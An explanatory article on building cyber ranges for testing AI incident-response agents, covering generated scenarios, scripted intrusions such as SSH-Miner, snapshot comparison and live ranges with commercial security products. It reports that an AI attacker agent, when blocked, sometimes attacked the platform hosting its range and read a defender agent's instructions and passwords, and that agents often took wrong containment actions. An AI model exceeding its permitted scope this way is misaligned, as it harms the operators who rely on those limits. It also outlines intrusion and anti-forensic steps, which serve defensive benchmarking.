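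The builder can use these failure types to find the problem. A grounding failure means the builder needs a different component, while a deployment failure may mean that the right container cannot run on this computer's processor. If the builder edits the preview, ScenarioForge matches components again and repeats the checks.

In the last step, ScenarioForge can automatically solve some of the challenges that its own generators create, but it leaves exploiting vulnerable services to a participant or a separate program. On the web shop's server, it would confirm that the application was running and that the conditions for the attack were in place, but not that the attack worked. Of the 867 objectives in the published collection, 457 rely on vulnerable services.

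### A finished collection and a test of new requests

Acosta and colleagues released 226 scenarios, each with 5 to 27 network nodes, and all of them passed every check. The complete process took about one to twelve minutes per scenario.

This result describes a finished collection. It does not measure yield, which is the share of all attempted builds that succeed, counting those the builders later repaired or dropped among the attempts. Acosta and colleagues drew their components from a catalogue they had already validated, and ran the scenarios on a version of CORE in which they had fixed several faults. They do not report how many drafts failed before they settled on the 226. Someone who downloads the collection can expect it to work on a similar computer, but the result does not show how likely a new scenario is to work at the first attempt.

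In a separate test with 50 new requests, Acosta and colleagues compared ScenarioForge, using either of two language models, with GPT-5.6 writing the CORE file directly. They gave the direct version more help in each round, and checked whether the network loaded and had the requested features, such as the right number of hosts.

| Method | Networks built, of 50 | Requested features present, of 160 |
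|---|---|---|
| ScenarioForge with Qwen3.8 | 50 | 160 |
| ScenarioForge with GPT-5.6 | 50 | 160 |
| GPT-5.6 alone, plain request | 4 | 88 |
| With an example file added | 28 | 136 |
| With the names of nodes and services added | 38 | 139 |
| With firewall terms added | 38 | 146 |
| With guidance on container images added | 41 | 147 |

A network counted as built if CORE could load it, even if nothing on it was running yet. When Acosta and colleagues started the ScenarioForge networks, 46 of the 50 from Qwen3.8 and 47 of the 50 from GPT-5.6 passed the first time. One of the seven failures passed unchanged on a second run, and the other six passed after the researchers replaced some components. The first-run total of 93 out of 100 is the closest figure they report to a yield, but these networks did not include the linked challenges of the main collection.

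The comparison with direct generation is also uneven, because GPT-5.6 alone had no catalogue, no checking tool and no chance to correct its errors. In tests of *AgentCyTE*, an earlier system from an overlapping team (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), three models produced a valid CORE file in only 17–28% of single attempts. When the models received the error messages and could try again for up to six rounds, they succeeded in 84–94% of cases, even when they had to write the whole file from scratch. Much of ScenarioForge's lead may therefore come from checking and repair. GPT-5.6 also needed more tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) inside ScenarioForge, about 41,000 per request compared with about 3,200 in the best direct version.

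### Why a working host may still be unrealistic

Earlier range generators relied more on people to write the specification. Acosta and colleagues describe SecGen, which creates random vulnerable machines within constraints written by hand, and CRACK, which verifies handwritten designs but relies on other software to build the machines.

*ARCeR* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a description in ordinary language. The system looks up a range-building platform's documentation, writes the configuration file and uses the platform's own checker to correct its syntax. It completed 18 of 20 test descriptions, but experts who compared the results with the requests found errors in five, two of which affected important features such as the simulated attack or malware. The checker had accepted all five because it tested only whether the platform could read the file.

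ScenarioForge's checks go further because they inspect the running network, but they compare it only with its specification. If the specification omits the host's history, a server with one account and empty logs can pass. For background traffic, ScenarioForge sends streams of data that imitate text, photos, audio or video, and 115 of the 532 connections in the collection carry what Acosta and colleagues call gibberish. This traffic can test whether data gets through a firewall, but it would not look like customers using a shop.

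For a compromised-host range, a builder could specify the host's history in the blueprint and check it in the same way. The logs should begin well before the attack, the accounts should have activity that fits their creation dates, and the scheduled jobs should have produced output. The builder could also give the untouched host to an investigator who has not seen the blueprint and ask what looks suspicious. The host probably needs more oddities if the investigator finds nothing. Before taking the clean snapshot, the builder should explain or remove any suspicious item they did not plant, because after the attack it would be hard to tell apart from the intruder's work.

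## Writing the attack and running it

Once the untouched host is ready, the builder needs evidence of an intrusion on it, and can produce that evidence in four ways.

| Method | Traces on the host | Repeatability | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting files | The files, plus anything else the builder adds | Complete | Other records on the host don't match the files |
| Replaying recorded logs | Log entries only | Complete | The entries refer to programs and accounts that the host lacks |
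| Running a scripted attack over the network | Everything the attack changes, plus marks of the script | High, apart from small differences in timing | A step fails, or the traces look automated |
| Letting an autonomous attacker loose | Everything the attack changes | Low | The attacker skips what the builder wanted to test |

Wang and colleagues run scripted attacks over the network, but don't describe how they write the scripts or set up the attacking systems.

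### Planted files and replayed logs

EviPlant, the system for making practice disks, can package a staged crime as well as a history of ordinary use. The package can be fairly complete because the software also captures changes to system files that the instructor never opened.

But overwriting is a problem when the target disk already has its own history. If the web shop's server has months of logins in its authentication log, a package containing the staged attack's log would replace them all.

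Planting can also leave traces of the planting program on the disk. In their tests, Scanlon and colleagues booted a virtual machine from the disk and ran the program inside it, which leaves such traces. Writing directly to the disk's storage blocks would avoid these traces, but they left that method for future work.

They also describe ForGe, which generates a disk in a Windows format from a scenario that can include random elements. It can hide data where ordinary browsing won't show it, such as the unused space after the end of a file. ForGe suits exercises in recovering hidden files, but an incident responder also has to work out how the files got there.

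Chona and colleagues use a deterministic program to assemble their episodes from replayed logs, so a builder can reproduce an episode, but any quirks of the original attack stay in the recording. The recordings come from OTRF, a public collection that *CAM-LDS* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) lists among the datasets made with scripted attacks. Replay works well when the agent searches only a log database. If a builder copied the same logs onto a victim host, an agent could look for the programs named in them and find nothing.

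### One login, four records

SecRespond's ban on planted attack files matters because one action on a computer usually changes several records at once.

Suppose an intruder logs in to the web shop's server as root at 03:12, opens the file that runs at every login and adds a line that restarts the miner. The table compares what the agent would find after this intrusion with what it would find if the builder had instead placed the altered file on the disk.

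| Record | After the real login | After planting the file |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication log | A root login from an outside address at 03:12 | No matching login |
| File times | A change to the login file at 03:14 | The time of planting, or one the builder chose |
| Shell history | The edit, among the intruder's other commands | No edit |
| Process records, if the host keeps them | The remote-login service starts a shell, which starts an editor | No such sequence |

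In the first case, an agent that finds the extra line can use the file's timestamp to look for the login, and the login to identify the intruder's address. In the second, the agent can still report that the line is malicious, but it has no evidence of who added it or how. SecRespond gives credit for connecting a finding to its cause, so a planted file would make part of the score impossible to earn.

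A careful builder could forge the other three records too, but each forged entry would have to match the rest in time, account and address. The builder would also have to remember every other record the attack would leave, such as the list of past sessions that Linux keeps separately from the authentication log. Running the attack produces these records automatically.

SecRespond's rule that attacks arrive over network protocols does not guarantee natural traces. A script could follow the rule by logging in over SSH, copying six finished files into place and logging out. The login would be authentic, but the shell history would contain none of the commands an intruder normally runs to set up a miner. The expert review of the scripts should catch such shortcuts. Outsiders can't repeat that review, though, because the released benchmark contains the evidence but no runnable attacks, which is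 a sensible precaution against misuse.

### SSH-Miner, step by step

SSH-Miner is the range that resembles the web shop's breach. Wang and colleagues list the main steps of its attack and some of the files the attack leaves. The other traces below, such as the scheduler's log entries, are ones that a Linux host of this kind normally records.

1. **Guessing the password.** An outside attacker uses Hydra, a password-guessing program, until one password works. Each failure normally adds a line to the authentication log with the time and the source address, and the success adds another. The security product also raises an alert about the successful guess.
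2. **Installing the miner.** The attacker puts the mining program in a hidden file in a temporary folder, under a name that resembles part of Linux's graphics system. A log file appears beside it. Two alerts cover the running miner and its outbound connection.
3. **Adding a scheduled task.** This changes root's list of scheduled jobs and triggers an alert. The scheduler normally logs each run as well.
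4. **Changing the login file.** An extra line runs whenever root opens a shell. The line and the file's modification time are the main traces. Of the 23 models tested, only eight found this change.
5. **Installing a system service.** The attacker adds a service called `system-update-helper`, which leaves a definition file and a link that starts the service when the machine boots. One alert reports an "autorun change", which probably refers to this service, since every model found it.
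6. **Clearing the authentication log.** This destroys the record of the failed guesses and of the successful login. It leaves a log that is suspiciously short for a server in regular use.

Clearing the log, the last step of the attack, didn't make it hard to establish how the attacker got in, as it should have. Every model scored at least 2.67 out of 3 for identifying the entry point, presumably because the first alert reports the successful guess. The models did far worse at recovering evidence of that guess from the disk, with the best averaging only 1 out of 3. To make the cleared log matter more, a builder would have to leave out that alert and keep a second record of the guessing.

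Wang and colleagues expect the agent to report two other artifacts, a "log backup" and "hydra residue". They don't explain who made the backup. The residue is also puzzling, because Hydra guesses passwords from outside and doesn't need to leave anything on the host it attacks. The attacker might have copied Hydra there afterwards to attack other machines, but the published attack chain has no such step. All but one of the 23 models scored zero for finding the residue. An agent can't deduce that it should look for an artifact that has no place in the attack chain.

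### What the script has to control

An attack script has to allow in advance for events that a human attacker would adapt to as they happened. *AttackMate* (Landauer, Hotwagner and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for writing such scripts, and the tool's features correspond to most of the problems a range builder will meet.

The order of the steps affects the evidence as well as the attack. In SSH-Miner, the script must clear the log after its last login. If it connected again afterwards to check on the miner, the host would add a line with the attacker's address to the emptied log.

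Some steps take an unpredictable amount of time. Password guessing might take seconds or several minutes to succeed, so a script that moved on after a fixed delay might try to install the miner before it had access. AttackMate can repeat a step until its output contains a sign of success. *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)* (2025) describes a similar system that checks an action's preconditions immediately before carrying it out. Neither feature helps when the target blocks the attack altogether. *LMDG* (2025), which presents a dataset of attacks that spread between Windows machines, discusses attacks that failed against recent versions of Windows with stronger defences.

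Delays also make the traces more convincing. If a script makes all its changes within one minute, an agent can sort the files by time and find nearly every artifact together. A scheduled task needs time to run at least once, or the scheduler's log will contain no sign of it. AttackMate offers fixed delays and random ones within a set range. Random delays make each run slightly different, which makes faults harder to reproduce. According to Scanlon and colleagues, Forensig2, an older generator of practice disks, avoids this by first making all the random choices and writing them into a fixed script, then running that script.

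The script should run on a separate attacker machine. If it ran on the victim, the network connections would appear to come from the victim, and the process records would lead back to the script. In *ATLASv2* (2024), the attacker worked from a separate Linux machine. Two researchers used the victim computers for ordinary work for about eight hours a day over four days. On the fifth day, they kept working while each attack began at a random moment in a set period, so malicious and ordinary events overlapped. In the first scenario, the period lasted from 13:12 to 13:40 and the attack began at 13:26.

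Finally, an attack script should log its own steps. AttackMate records when each step starts, and a builder can label the steps with ATT&CK techniques and match those times to the victim's logs. On a busy host, some events will still be hard to match to a step. For *CAM-LDS*, Landauer and colleagues ran seven attack scenarios on an idle network to minimize unrelated events. A range builder could likewise run the script on an idle copy of the host first, then use those traces as a reference for the busy one.

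### Deliberate concealment

Real intruders often hide their work, so the attack script has to hide some of its own. *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) describes fifty attack scenarios in which the attackers either removed their traces at the end or left some on purpose for the defenders. In a scored range, the script should remove some traces but leave evidence of every step that has a checkpoint. Otherwise, no agent could find the step, and the checkpoint would reward guessing.

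Most of the concealment in SecRespond leaves evidence to find. In Redis-RCE, the attacker forges the miner's timestamp so that the file doesn't stand out in a timeline. Linux stores one time for the last change to a file's contents and another for the last change to its attributes, such as its permissions. An intruder can easily set the first, but doing so updates the second. An agent that compares the two may notice the forgery if the disk snapshot preserves both.

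In ASP.NET-ViewState, the attacker clears the event logs. Windows records an event when its security log is cleared, so the clearing itself leaves evidence. The prompt for the Windows ranges includes an instruction to look for that event, which makes the range a weaker test of whether the agent can detect the concealment on its own. In Log4j-RCE, the attacker truncates the authentication log, and an alert reports the tampering.

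### What Caldera and Atomic Red Team supply

A builder can use adversary-emulation tools instead of writing every step of the attack from scratch. These programs imitate known attacker behaviour so that defenders can test themselves against it.

Atomic Red Team, from the security company Red Canary, is a library of small tests, most of which carry out a single technique. It covers 14 of ATT&CK's 15 tactics but does not plan attacks, according to *Bounty Hunter* (2025). MITRE's Caldera can join techniques into longer attacks. Its library has more than 1,700 actions for use after a break-in, some of which reuse code from Atomic Red Team.

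Caldera controls each victim through a small program that the builder installs there in advance. (Caldera's documentation calls this program an agent, but it does not involve a language model.) A central server sends the program actions and collects the results, which makes an attack easy to repeat and audit. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) used Caldera on an industrial test network for these reasons, but carried out by hand the techniques that Caldera lacked, and found complex attacks difficult to automate fully.

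The installed program causes three problems for a compromised-host range. First, Caldera mainly covers what happens after the break-in, so a builder would need another tool for the password guessing in SSH-Miner. Second, antivirus software often detects the program, so users commonly turn the antivirus off. That would be awkward in SecRespond, where a security product has to monitor the attack and produce the alerts. Third, the program appears in the evidence, although no real intruder would have used it.

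*SoK* (2020), a survey of such tools, also lists a built-in cleanup function among Caldera's features. Cleanup is useful after a test on a company's own network, but leaving it on in a range might delete the artifacts the agent is supposed to find.

### Where scripted attacks differ from human ones

Landauer and colleagues ran the same attacks with Caldera and AttackMate and compared the logs. In one scenario, the attacker had to alter a maintenance script that the system ran regularly with full privileges. Caldera can't operate an ordinary text editor, so the researchers made the change with a program that edits files in a single command. The victim's audit log then contained the whole malicious line. AttackMate typed the same kind of change into a text editor, as a person would, and the log recorded only that someone had opened the file.

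In another scenario, the attacker recorded network traffic. Linux normally logs the start and end of such a recording, but with Caldera the end entry was missing because Caldera had no way to interrupt the recording. The researchers could restore the entry by adding a time limit, but the audit log then showed that a timer program had started the recording, and few human attackers would bother to use one.

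Many tools also run each command in a separate session, whereas a person tends to log in once and keep working. A victim host would then show a burst of short logins. It might also have no shell history, since the usual Linux shell doesn't save commands run this way. Handwritten scripts can have the same faults, so avoiding Caldera is not enough to make an attack look human.

These examples somewhat favour AttackMate because its developers chose scenarios with interactive programs and remote connections, which Caldera handles badly. They acknowledge that an expert could make Caldera behave much like AttackMate. But they also cite an independent comparison in which Elgh and colleagues found that attacks run with emulation tools produced significantly more log events, and more kinds of event, than the same attacks carried out by hand.

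The extra events could make a benchmark too easy, because an agent might learn to look for signs of automation, which would help less against a human intruder. But many real attacks on servers are automated too, and a cryptomining campaign that breaks into thousands of machines is unlikely to involve editing files by hand on each one. The builder should therefore decide in the blueprint whether the intruder is a person or a program. A burst of identical short logins would be more realistic in SSH-Miner than in a slow theft of company data.

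Landauer and colleagues describe Lore, a tool that uses attack graphs and machine-learning models to choose its next move. In a study by Lore's developers, participants in a cyber exercise couldn't distinguish its attacks from those of human teams. An AI agent that searches every log on a disk might notice signs of automation that the participants missed.

### Attackers that choose their own steps

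Lore is a partly autonomous attacker that chooses among steps its designers have prepared. Other attackers are more autonomous and use a language model to plan the attack or operate the tools. The traces come from working attacks, and the builder doesn't have to anticipate every delay or failure. But the builder can't be sure which weakness the attacker will use or whether it will install a persistence mechanism.

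Two related datasets illustrate the trade-off between human attackers and scripts. For UWF-ZeekData22, students attacked a network during an exercise. Their attacks covered 36 techniques and all 14 ATT&CK tactics that existed at the time, but the vast majority of events were reconnaissance, such as scanning for open ports. For the follow-up, UWF-ZeekData24, the researchers replaced the students with scripts. They reported fewer labelling errors, less noise and more accurate timestamps, according to *CAM-LDS*, but coverage fell to seven tactics and five techniques. Scripted attacks can be broader, and those in *CAM-LDS* cover 81 techniques.

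Labelling also takes more work when nobody planned the attack. For CasinoLimit, 114 penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, attacked an imitation casino network over ten hours. The researchers then had to label the traces by hand.

A builder could leave the attack entirely to real intruders by putting a weak server, known as a honeypot, on the internet. Scanlon and colleagues point out that most attacks on honeypots are automated and few are carried out directly by a person. Analyses of the interesting attacks are often published online, so a language model may have read them in training.

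Poor repeatability matters less for a frozen disk, which needs only one good run, than for a live exercise. The larger problem is that the builder can't write the checklist until someone has worked out what the attacker did. If the run lacks half of the planned skills, the builder has to restore the host and try again. Landauer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a planning program find a workable attack, which the builder then turns into a fixed script. The builder could then adjust the timing, add a persistence mechanism that the plan lacked and run the attack again on a clean host.

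## Saving the host before and after the attack, and resetting live ranges

A builder saves the victim host twice. The builder can use the clean snapshot, taken just before the attack, to restore the host if the attack fails, or later to see what the attack changed. The agent receives the post-attack snapshot as its evidence.

Wang and colleagues name both stages but don't describe how they carried them out. They list the post-attack snapshot last, after the stage that validates the repair. Repairing the host would have destroyed much of the evidence, so they presumably worked on a copy or restored the host to its compromised state afterwards.

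### Comparing the two snapshots

*A general strategy for differential forensic analysis* (Garfinkel, Nelson and Young, 2012) describes a method for comparing a baseline disk image with a final one. The paper's program looks for the path of each file in the final image among the baseline's paths. If the path is missing, the file is new. If the path exists, the program compares the modification times and the hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Any baseline path with no match in the final image belongs to a deleted file. The program also uses the file system's internal file numbers to recognise renamed files, which a simpler comparison would report as one deletion and one new file.

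Suppose a builder saves the web shop's server at 02:00, runs the attack from 03:00 to 03:40 and saves the server again at 06:00. The table shows what happens to nine of the server's files.

| File | At 02:00 | At 06:00 | Reported change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root's login file | 17 lines | 18 lines | Contents | The intruder added a line |
| Service definition | Absent | Present | New file | The intruder installed a service |
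| Mining program | Absent | Present, dated last year | New file | The intruder installed it and forged the date |
| Authentication log | 4,210 lines | 6 lines | Contents | The intruder cleared it |
| Nightly backup | Yesterday's | Today's | Contents | The backup job ran at 03:30 |
| Web server log | 51,000 lines | 53,400 lines | Contents | Customers visited the shop |
| Shop database | 80 MB | 81 MB | Contents | Customers placed orders, and the intruder added an administrator |
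| Remote-login settings | Root login allowed | Root login allowed | None | The weakness was already there |
| Installation script | Absent | Absent | None | The intruder created it and then deleted it |

The comparison lists seven files. The builder can't separate the attack's changes from the ordinary ones by time alone, because the backup ran during the attack. To help separate them, the builder does a control run, which means restoring the clean snapshot, letting the server run for the same four hours without an attack, and comparing the result with the same baseline.

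Four of the seven files (the backup, both logs and the database) also change in the control run. The builder can ignore the backup and the web server log, but not the authentication log, which grows in the control run and shrinks in the attack, or the database, which gains a new administrator only in the attack. For files like these, the builder has to compare individual lines or database rows. SecRespond's ASP.NET-ViewState range poses the same problem because one of its backdoors is a trigger inside a Microsoft SQL database and another is an entry in a large Windows repository file.

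On a whole disk, ordinary changes can far outnumber the intruder's. When Garfinkel and colleagues compared images of an office computer from a staged investigation, software updates and Windows background activity dominated the output. Because they were looking for pictures, they could search for a single file type, which narrowed one comparison to just over 300 changed files. A range builder can't filter this way, because an intruder may change files of any type. EviPlant, the system for making practice disks, can record an event as small as one restart, according to Scanlon and colleagues. A builder could use such a record to discount the changes a restart makes on its own.

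File dates can also reveal tampering. The mining program carries last year's date but was not on the host at 02:00, so the date is misleading. Garfinkel and colleagues recommend looking for such contradictions, but warn that they can have innocent causes, such as copying a file in a way that preserves its old modification date. The builder can tell from the attack script's log whether the attack changed the date.

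*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how investigators used before-and-after images to isolate the traces of a single action, then inspected the changed files by hand. A range builder could do the same in a rehearsal by saving the host after every step of the attack. Comparing the saved images would show which step produced each trace, and the images would preserve the installation script if the intruder deleted it in a later step.

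Even then, the comparison would not show the remote-login settings, because they didn't change. It would also miss most data theft, since reading a file doesn't change its contents. A builder who wrote a checklist only from the reported changes would leave out the weakness that let the intruder in.

### The SecRespond archives

Wang and colleagues release each range as a separate compressed archive, so a user can download and unpack one without the other nine. Each archive comes with a checksum, a code that the user can recalculate to confirm that the download is intact. A smaller version on GitHub has the prompts, alerts and checklists but no disks.

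The agent should have read-only access to the unpacked disk, but the supplied script doesn't enforce this. The script reads the directory in place, so the user has to make the directory read-only or provide a separate copy. Otherwise, one agent could alter a file that the next agent needs. The checksum wouldn't reveal the change because it covers only the archive. Unpacking the archive again before each run would solve the problem.

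The release has no clean snapshots, so outsiders can't repeat the before-and-after comparison. The agent can't make that comparison either, which is realistic. Garfinkel and colleagues point out that investigators usually image a disk only after the misuse, which makes a baseline hard to establish.

Before publication, Wang and colleagues replaced real credentials, keys and personal data on the disks with placeholders. They don't explain how, and a careless replacement could damage the evidence. In NPM-Worm, the worm copies a private key and other credentials from a developer's home folder into a hidden cache. If the original and the copy received different placeholders, an agent couldn't confirm that the cached key was the stolen one. A placeholder can also hide a weak password that the agent is supposed to report. Editing a file updates its modification time, so the file will seem to have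 changed after the attack unless the builder restores the old time.

Some secrets are hard to find. For example, the ASP.NET-ViewState disk includes a dump of the Windows login process's memory, and a plain-text search could miss a password stored there in another form. A builder can avoid most of this work by using invented names and passwords from the start.

### What a directory copy leaves out

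SecRespond's "disk" is a directory tree, a copy of the host's files and folders. A full disk image copies every block, including the unused space where deleted data may survive. A running machine holds even more evidence, but it keeps changing.

| Evidence | Directory copy | Full disk image | Running machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing files | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they may change |
| Deleted files | No | Often recoverable in part | Recoverable until something overwrites them |
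| File times and owners | Depends on the copying method | Yes | Yes |
| Processes, memory and connections | No | No, apart from fragments saved to disk | Yes |

For example, parts of SSH-Miner's cleared authentication log might survive in the unused space of the original disk, but an agent with only a directory copy cannot look for them.

Unpacking the archive also loses evidence. On the original Redis-RCE disk, an agent could expose the miner's forged timestamp by comparing it with the time the file's attributes last changed. Linux resets that time during unpacking, so the comparison no longer works.

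The files' original owners can also be lost, because when a user unpacks the archive from an ordinary account, that account normally becomes the owner of every file. In Jenkins-RCE, one backdoor is a program that runs with full control of the machine because root owns it. The user has to unpack the archive as root to preserve this clue.

Memory requires a separate capture while the machine is running. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) took full disk images before and after installing the software it studied, and also captured memory while the software was in use, because memory often contains material that never reaches the disk. An agent could probably use such a capture if a builder supplied one. In tests in *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026), ChatGPT and Gemini explained the output of a memory-analysis program, including signs of hidden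 processes and of code injected into legitimate ones.

The Windows ranges have an additional problem because the agent reads Windows files on a Linux machine. Scheduled tasks are easy to read because Windows stores them as text, but the registry (where Windows keeps most of its settings), the event logs and the WMI repository are in binary formats. In the task prompt, Wang and colleagues suggest using `strings`, which extracts readable text from any file, and searching the result.

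A text search works for a file path or a service name, but it loses the structure of the records. Windows event logs store each event's number and time in binary, so the search can miss the event numbers listed in the prompt, such as 1102 for a cleared log, and it can't put the events in order. In RDP-Service-Abuse, the agent has to reconstruct the timeline of remote-desktop logins from these logs.

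An agent can get around the problem by using a program that can read the log format, if the analysis machine has one, or by writing its own. Detection scores on that range ran from 42.0% to 89.5%, so at least one model recovered most of what the checklist required. Some of the spread may reflect skill with file formats more than skill at investigating intrusions. A builder who wanted to test only investigation skill could supply the logs as text.

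### An eight-host live range

In a live range, the builder has to return every machine and service to its starting state between tests. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) describes how hard this is with a commercial security product. Prinos and Brush both work at Horizon3.ai, the security vendor that makes NodeZero, the automated attacker in their range.

Their range has seven Windows hosts and one Linux host on Microsoft's Azure cloud, arranged as a company network with three groups of accounts and machines. Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial EDR product, monitors the hosts. Its automatic response component can restrict a user account or isolate a machine without human approval. Prinos and Brush left this component at its default setting of full automation.

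The agent under test picks from a catalogue of 26 security policies, such as blocking programs that try to steal passwords from memory, and NodeZero then attacks the network again. The agent doesn't investigate a breach, but anyone who tests incident response on live machines with a similar product would have to reset the same kinds of state.

One attack takes one to two hours, so a failed experiment wastes a lot of time. The framework runs seven checks in parallel before an experiment starts, and can repair some of the problems itself.

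| Check | Automatic repair |
|---|---|
| Can the controller reach every host? | Yes |
| Is Microsoft Defender working on the hosts, and how high is their risk score? | Partly |
| Are the Amazon cloud credentials valid? | No |
| Are the Azure account and resources available? | No |
| Does the machine that launches the attacks have free disk space? | Yes |
| Can the controller find the database that stores the attack records? | No |
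| Is another attack already running? | No |

An experiment then proceeds as follows:

1. The framework gives all hosts the same baseline settings, and NodeZero attacks them to measure the starting state.
2. The agent receives the results and chooses policies, within a budget that limits how many it can change per round.
3. The framework applies the policies and waits for the machines to restart.
4. NodeZero attacks again.
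5. The framework collects NodeZero's record of its own actions, Microsoft Defender's alerts and the Windows logs, and matches them by host and time.
6. It compares the results with the previous round and returns to step 2, for up to ten rounds.
7. At the end, it removes the policies, closes the alerts and incidents, and reconnects any isolated machines.

### How old alerts spoiled new attacks

In early trials, alerts from one attack were still open when the next began. As the alerts accumulated, Microsoft Defender rated the hosts as high-risk and its automatic response became more aggressive. It restricted user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials and move between hosts. Several attacks in a row produced almost no data.

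Restoring the hosts from clean snapshots would probably not have prevented this, because the alerts and risk scores were stored in Microsoft's cloud, not on the hosts' disks. Prinos and Brush added a cleanup that closes alerts, reconnects machines and resets risk scores. Someone still had to lift the restrictions on a user account by hand in the product's web portal, because Microsoft offered no API for it.

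Near-empty results are dangerous because they look like successful defence. If an agent had chosen its policies just before one of those attacks, it would have scored well on a simple count of the attacker's successes. The preflight stage only warns about old alerts and lets the experiment continue, although its repair mode can clear them. A builder might therefore prefer to have old alerts stop the experiment.

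On Nyberg and colleagues' live network, one machine ran without its monitoring program for the entire evaluation, and nobody noticed. Even when the defender had cut the attacker off from other machines, the attacker could still carry out some actions from that one. The second check in the table is designed to catch this kind of fault. In the team's first configuration, the simulated users could also turn machines on, as real employees would, and this undid the defender's decision to shut those machines down.

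### What the benchmark could and couldn't measure

Prinos and Brush compared two models as defenders, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, a smaller security model from Cisco. They ran four pairs of trials, with one baseline attack per pair and 16 attacks after the models began choosing policies. In six of the eight trials, the models ended up with the same three policies, though not always in the same mode. The next table shows the number of blocks, of two kinds, by Microsoft's automatic response, which neither model controlled.

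| Pair | Baseline attack | Last attack with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack with Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

The numbers vary far too much to show whether the models' choices had an effect. In pair 4, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to leave one protection off, its default setting, yet automatic blocks rose from 71 to 924. In a benchmark that counted all blocks together, this rise would have looked like a large improvement by the model.

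The main lesson is to separate what the agent did from what the product did on its own. Prinos and Brush traced each block to its source and found that policies the models chose accounted for 1.8% of blocks in the Claude trials and 0.7% in the others. Switching off the automatic response would isolate the agent's contribution, but the range would differ from a company that uses the default setting. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the two contributions side by side and using separate experiments to isolate individual components.

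They also conclude that the product's own behaviour varies between runs. Between baseline attacks on 18 and 20 May, with the same settings and no policies from the models, automatic blocks increased from 111 to 991, and new types of block appeared. Leftover alerts may explain part of that increase, because the full cleanup between runs began only after the second pair. But the jump to 924 came later, so the cleanup did not remove the variation. Nearly all the restrictions applied to the one user account that NodeZero used to enter the network, so an attack from a different account might have produced different results.

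Microsoft designed Defender's records for security analysts, not for experiments. Defender reports some blocks only once per process per hour, with the time of the first. The policy against password theft fired 55 times during 370 attempts by NodeZero to steal credentials, but most of the 55 came from ordinary Windows processes, and no block appeared within a minute of a matching attempt. The policy could have stopped more than the 15% of attempts that these counts suggest, or none at all.

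For this reason, Prinos and Brush recommend checking the product's records against the attacker's. They did this for 15 actions in which NodeZero had delivered a malicious program but something stopped it from running. Microsoft Defender had recorded a matching block for 13 of them. The sample is small, but the other two would have gone unnoticed without the attacker's record.

A builder could reduce the remaining uncertainty by repeating the baseline attack between trials and discarding any trial where the baseline had shifted too far. Each attack takes one to two hours, so this would lengthen the experiment considerably. The range covers only one network, one attacker and one security product, and other products may drift more or less.

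### Ranges with active defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes a variant in which AI defenders work while an AI attacker tries to break in. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first ran the attacker alone, then repeated the scenario with a defender that had full knowledge of the network. In their two most realistic scenarios, which already contained malware from an earlier intrusion, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker.

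In the scenario modelled on a technology company, a defender using Claude Opus 4.6 changed every password in the company's main account system but left the default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, found a record of the defender's commands and read a new administrator password from it. On a frozen disk, the same password change would have looked sound in a repair plan, because the plan would never have created the log that exposed the password.

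The attack still took 12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes in the best run without a defender, and the attacker took over 6 hosts instead of 11. The defender seems to have clearly helped, but each version of the scenario had only one or two runs. In the other run without a defender, several workstations crashed and the attacker also took over just 6 hosts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that defenders' coverage varies between runs and that a fair evaluation needs many runs.

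Agents can also break the separation between the two sides. In one experiment, the attacker and defender shared a management machine, where the attacker read the defender's instructions, including administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. When the attacker was blocked, it sometimes attacked the platform that hosted the range, so the researchers had to tell it in its instructions that the platform was off limits.

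### Choosing between frozen and live

| | Frozen disk | Live range |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Every agent starts with identical evidence | Runs differ, even after a reset |
| Cost of a test | Storage and model use | Running machines, attack time, model use and often licences |
| Response tested | Investigation and a written plan | Actions and their side effects |

The builder needs to carry out the attack successfully only once, because any number of agents can investigate the same saved disk. An agent's work can still vary from run to run, even though the disk is the same each time.

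In a live range, every test needs its own attack. Ten rounds in the framework of Prinos and Brush would take 10 to 20 hours, and both NodeZero and the Microsoft licence cost money. Running the models can be a small part of the total cost. On two simpler test networks, with 6 and 30 hosts, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paid $1.31 to $63 per session for the defending agents, and the highest figure was for 30 agents working at once. Reliability can be a larger problem. On a commercial training platform, 8 of 10 runs with one model ended early because connections were lost or software stopped responding.

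Live testing adds evidence about whether agents hold back when they should. *OpenSec* (2026) reports a test in which agents carry out containment actions and lose points for wrong ones. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its episodes, and at least one action was wrong in 82.5% of them. All four models tested identified the real threat whenever they acted, so scoring only threat identification would not have revealed the wrong actions.

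A builder can combine the two approaches by starting a new virtual machine from the post-attack snapshot for each agent, letting the agent repair it, and then deleting it. This requires a full disk image, since a directory copy won't normally boot. Each agent would begin with the same files, and the builder could see whether the miner came back or the shop stopped taking orders. If the snapshot includes memory, the machine can resume with the intruder's programs still running. Otherwise it has to boot, which adds new log entries, and the agent sees only the programs that survive a restart.

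## Checking that the attack worked and that the host can be repaired

An attack script can finish without an error and still leave the range unusable. One step may have failed quietly, or a later step may have erased the only evidence of an earlier one. SecRespond's pipeline has stages called attack verification and remediation validation, but Wang and colleagues don't describe either. A builder has to answer four questions in these stages.

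| Question | Check | False result without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Did each attack step succeed? | Look for its effect on the host | The checklist includes an event that never happened, and an accurate report loses points |
| Did its trace survive to the snapshot? | Look for the trace in the copy that the agent will receive | The agent loses points for missing evidence that no longer exists |
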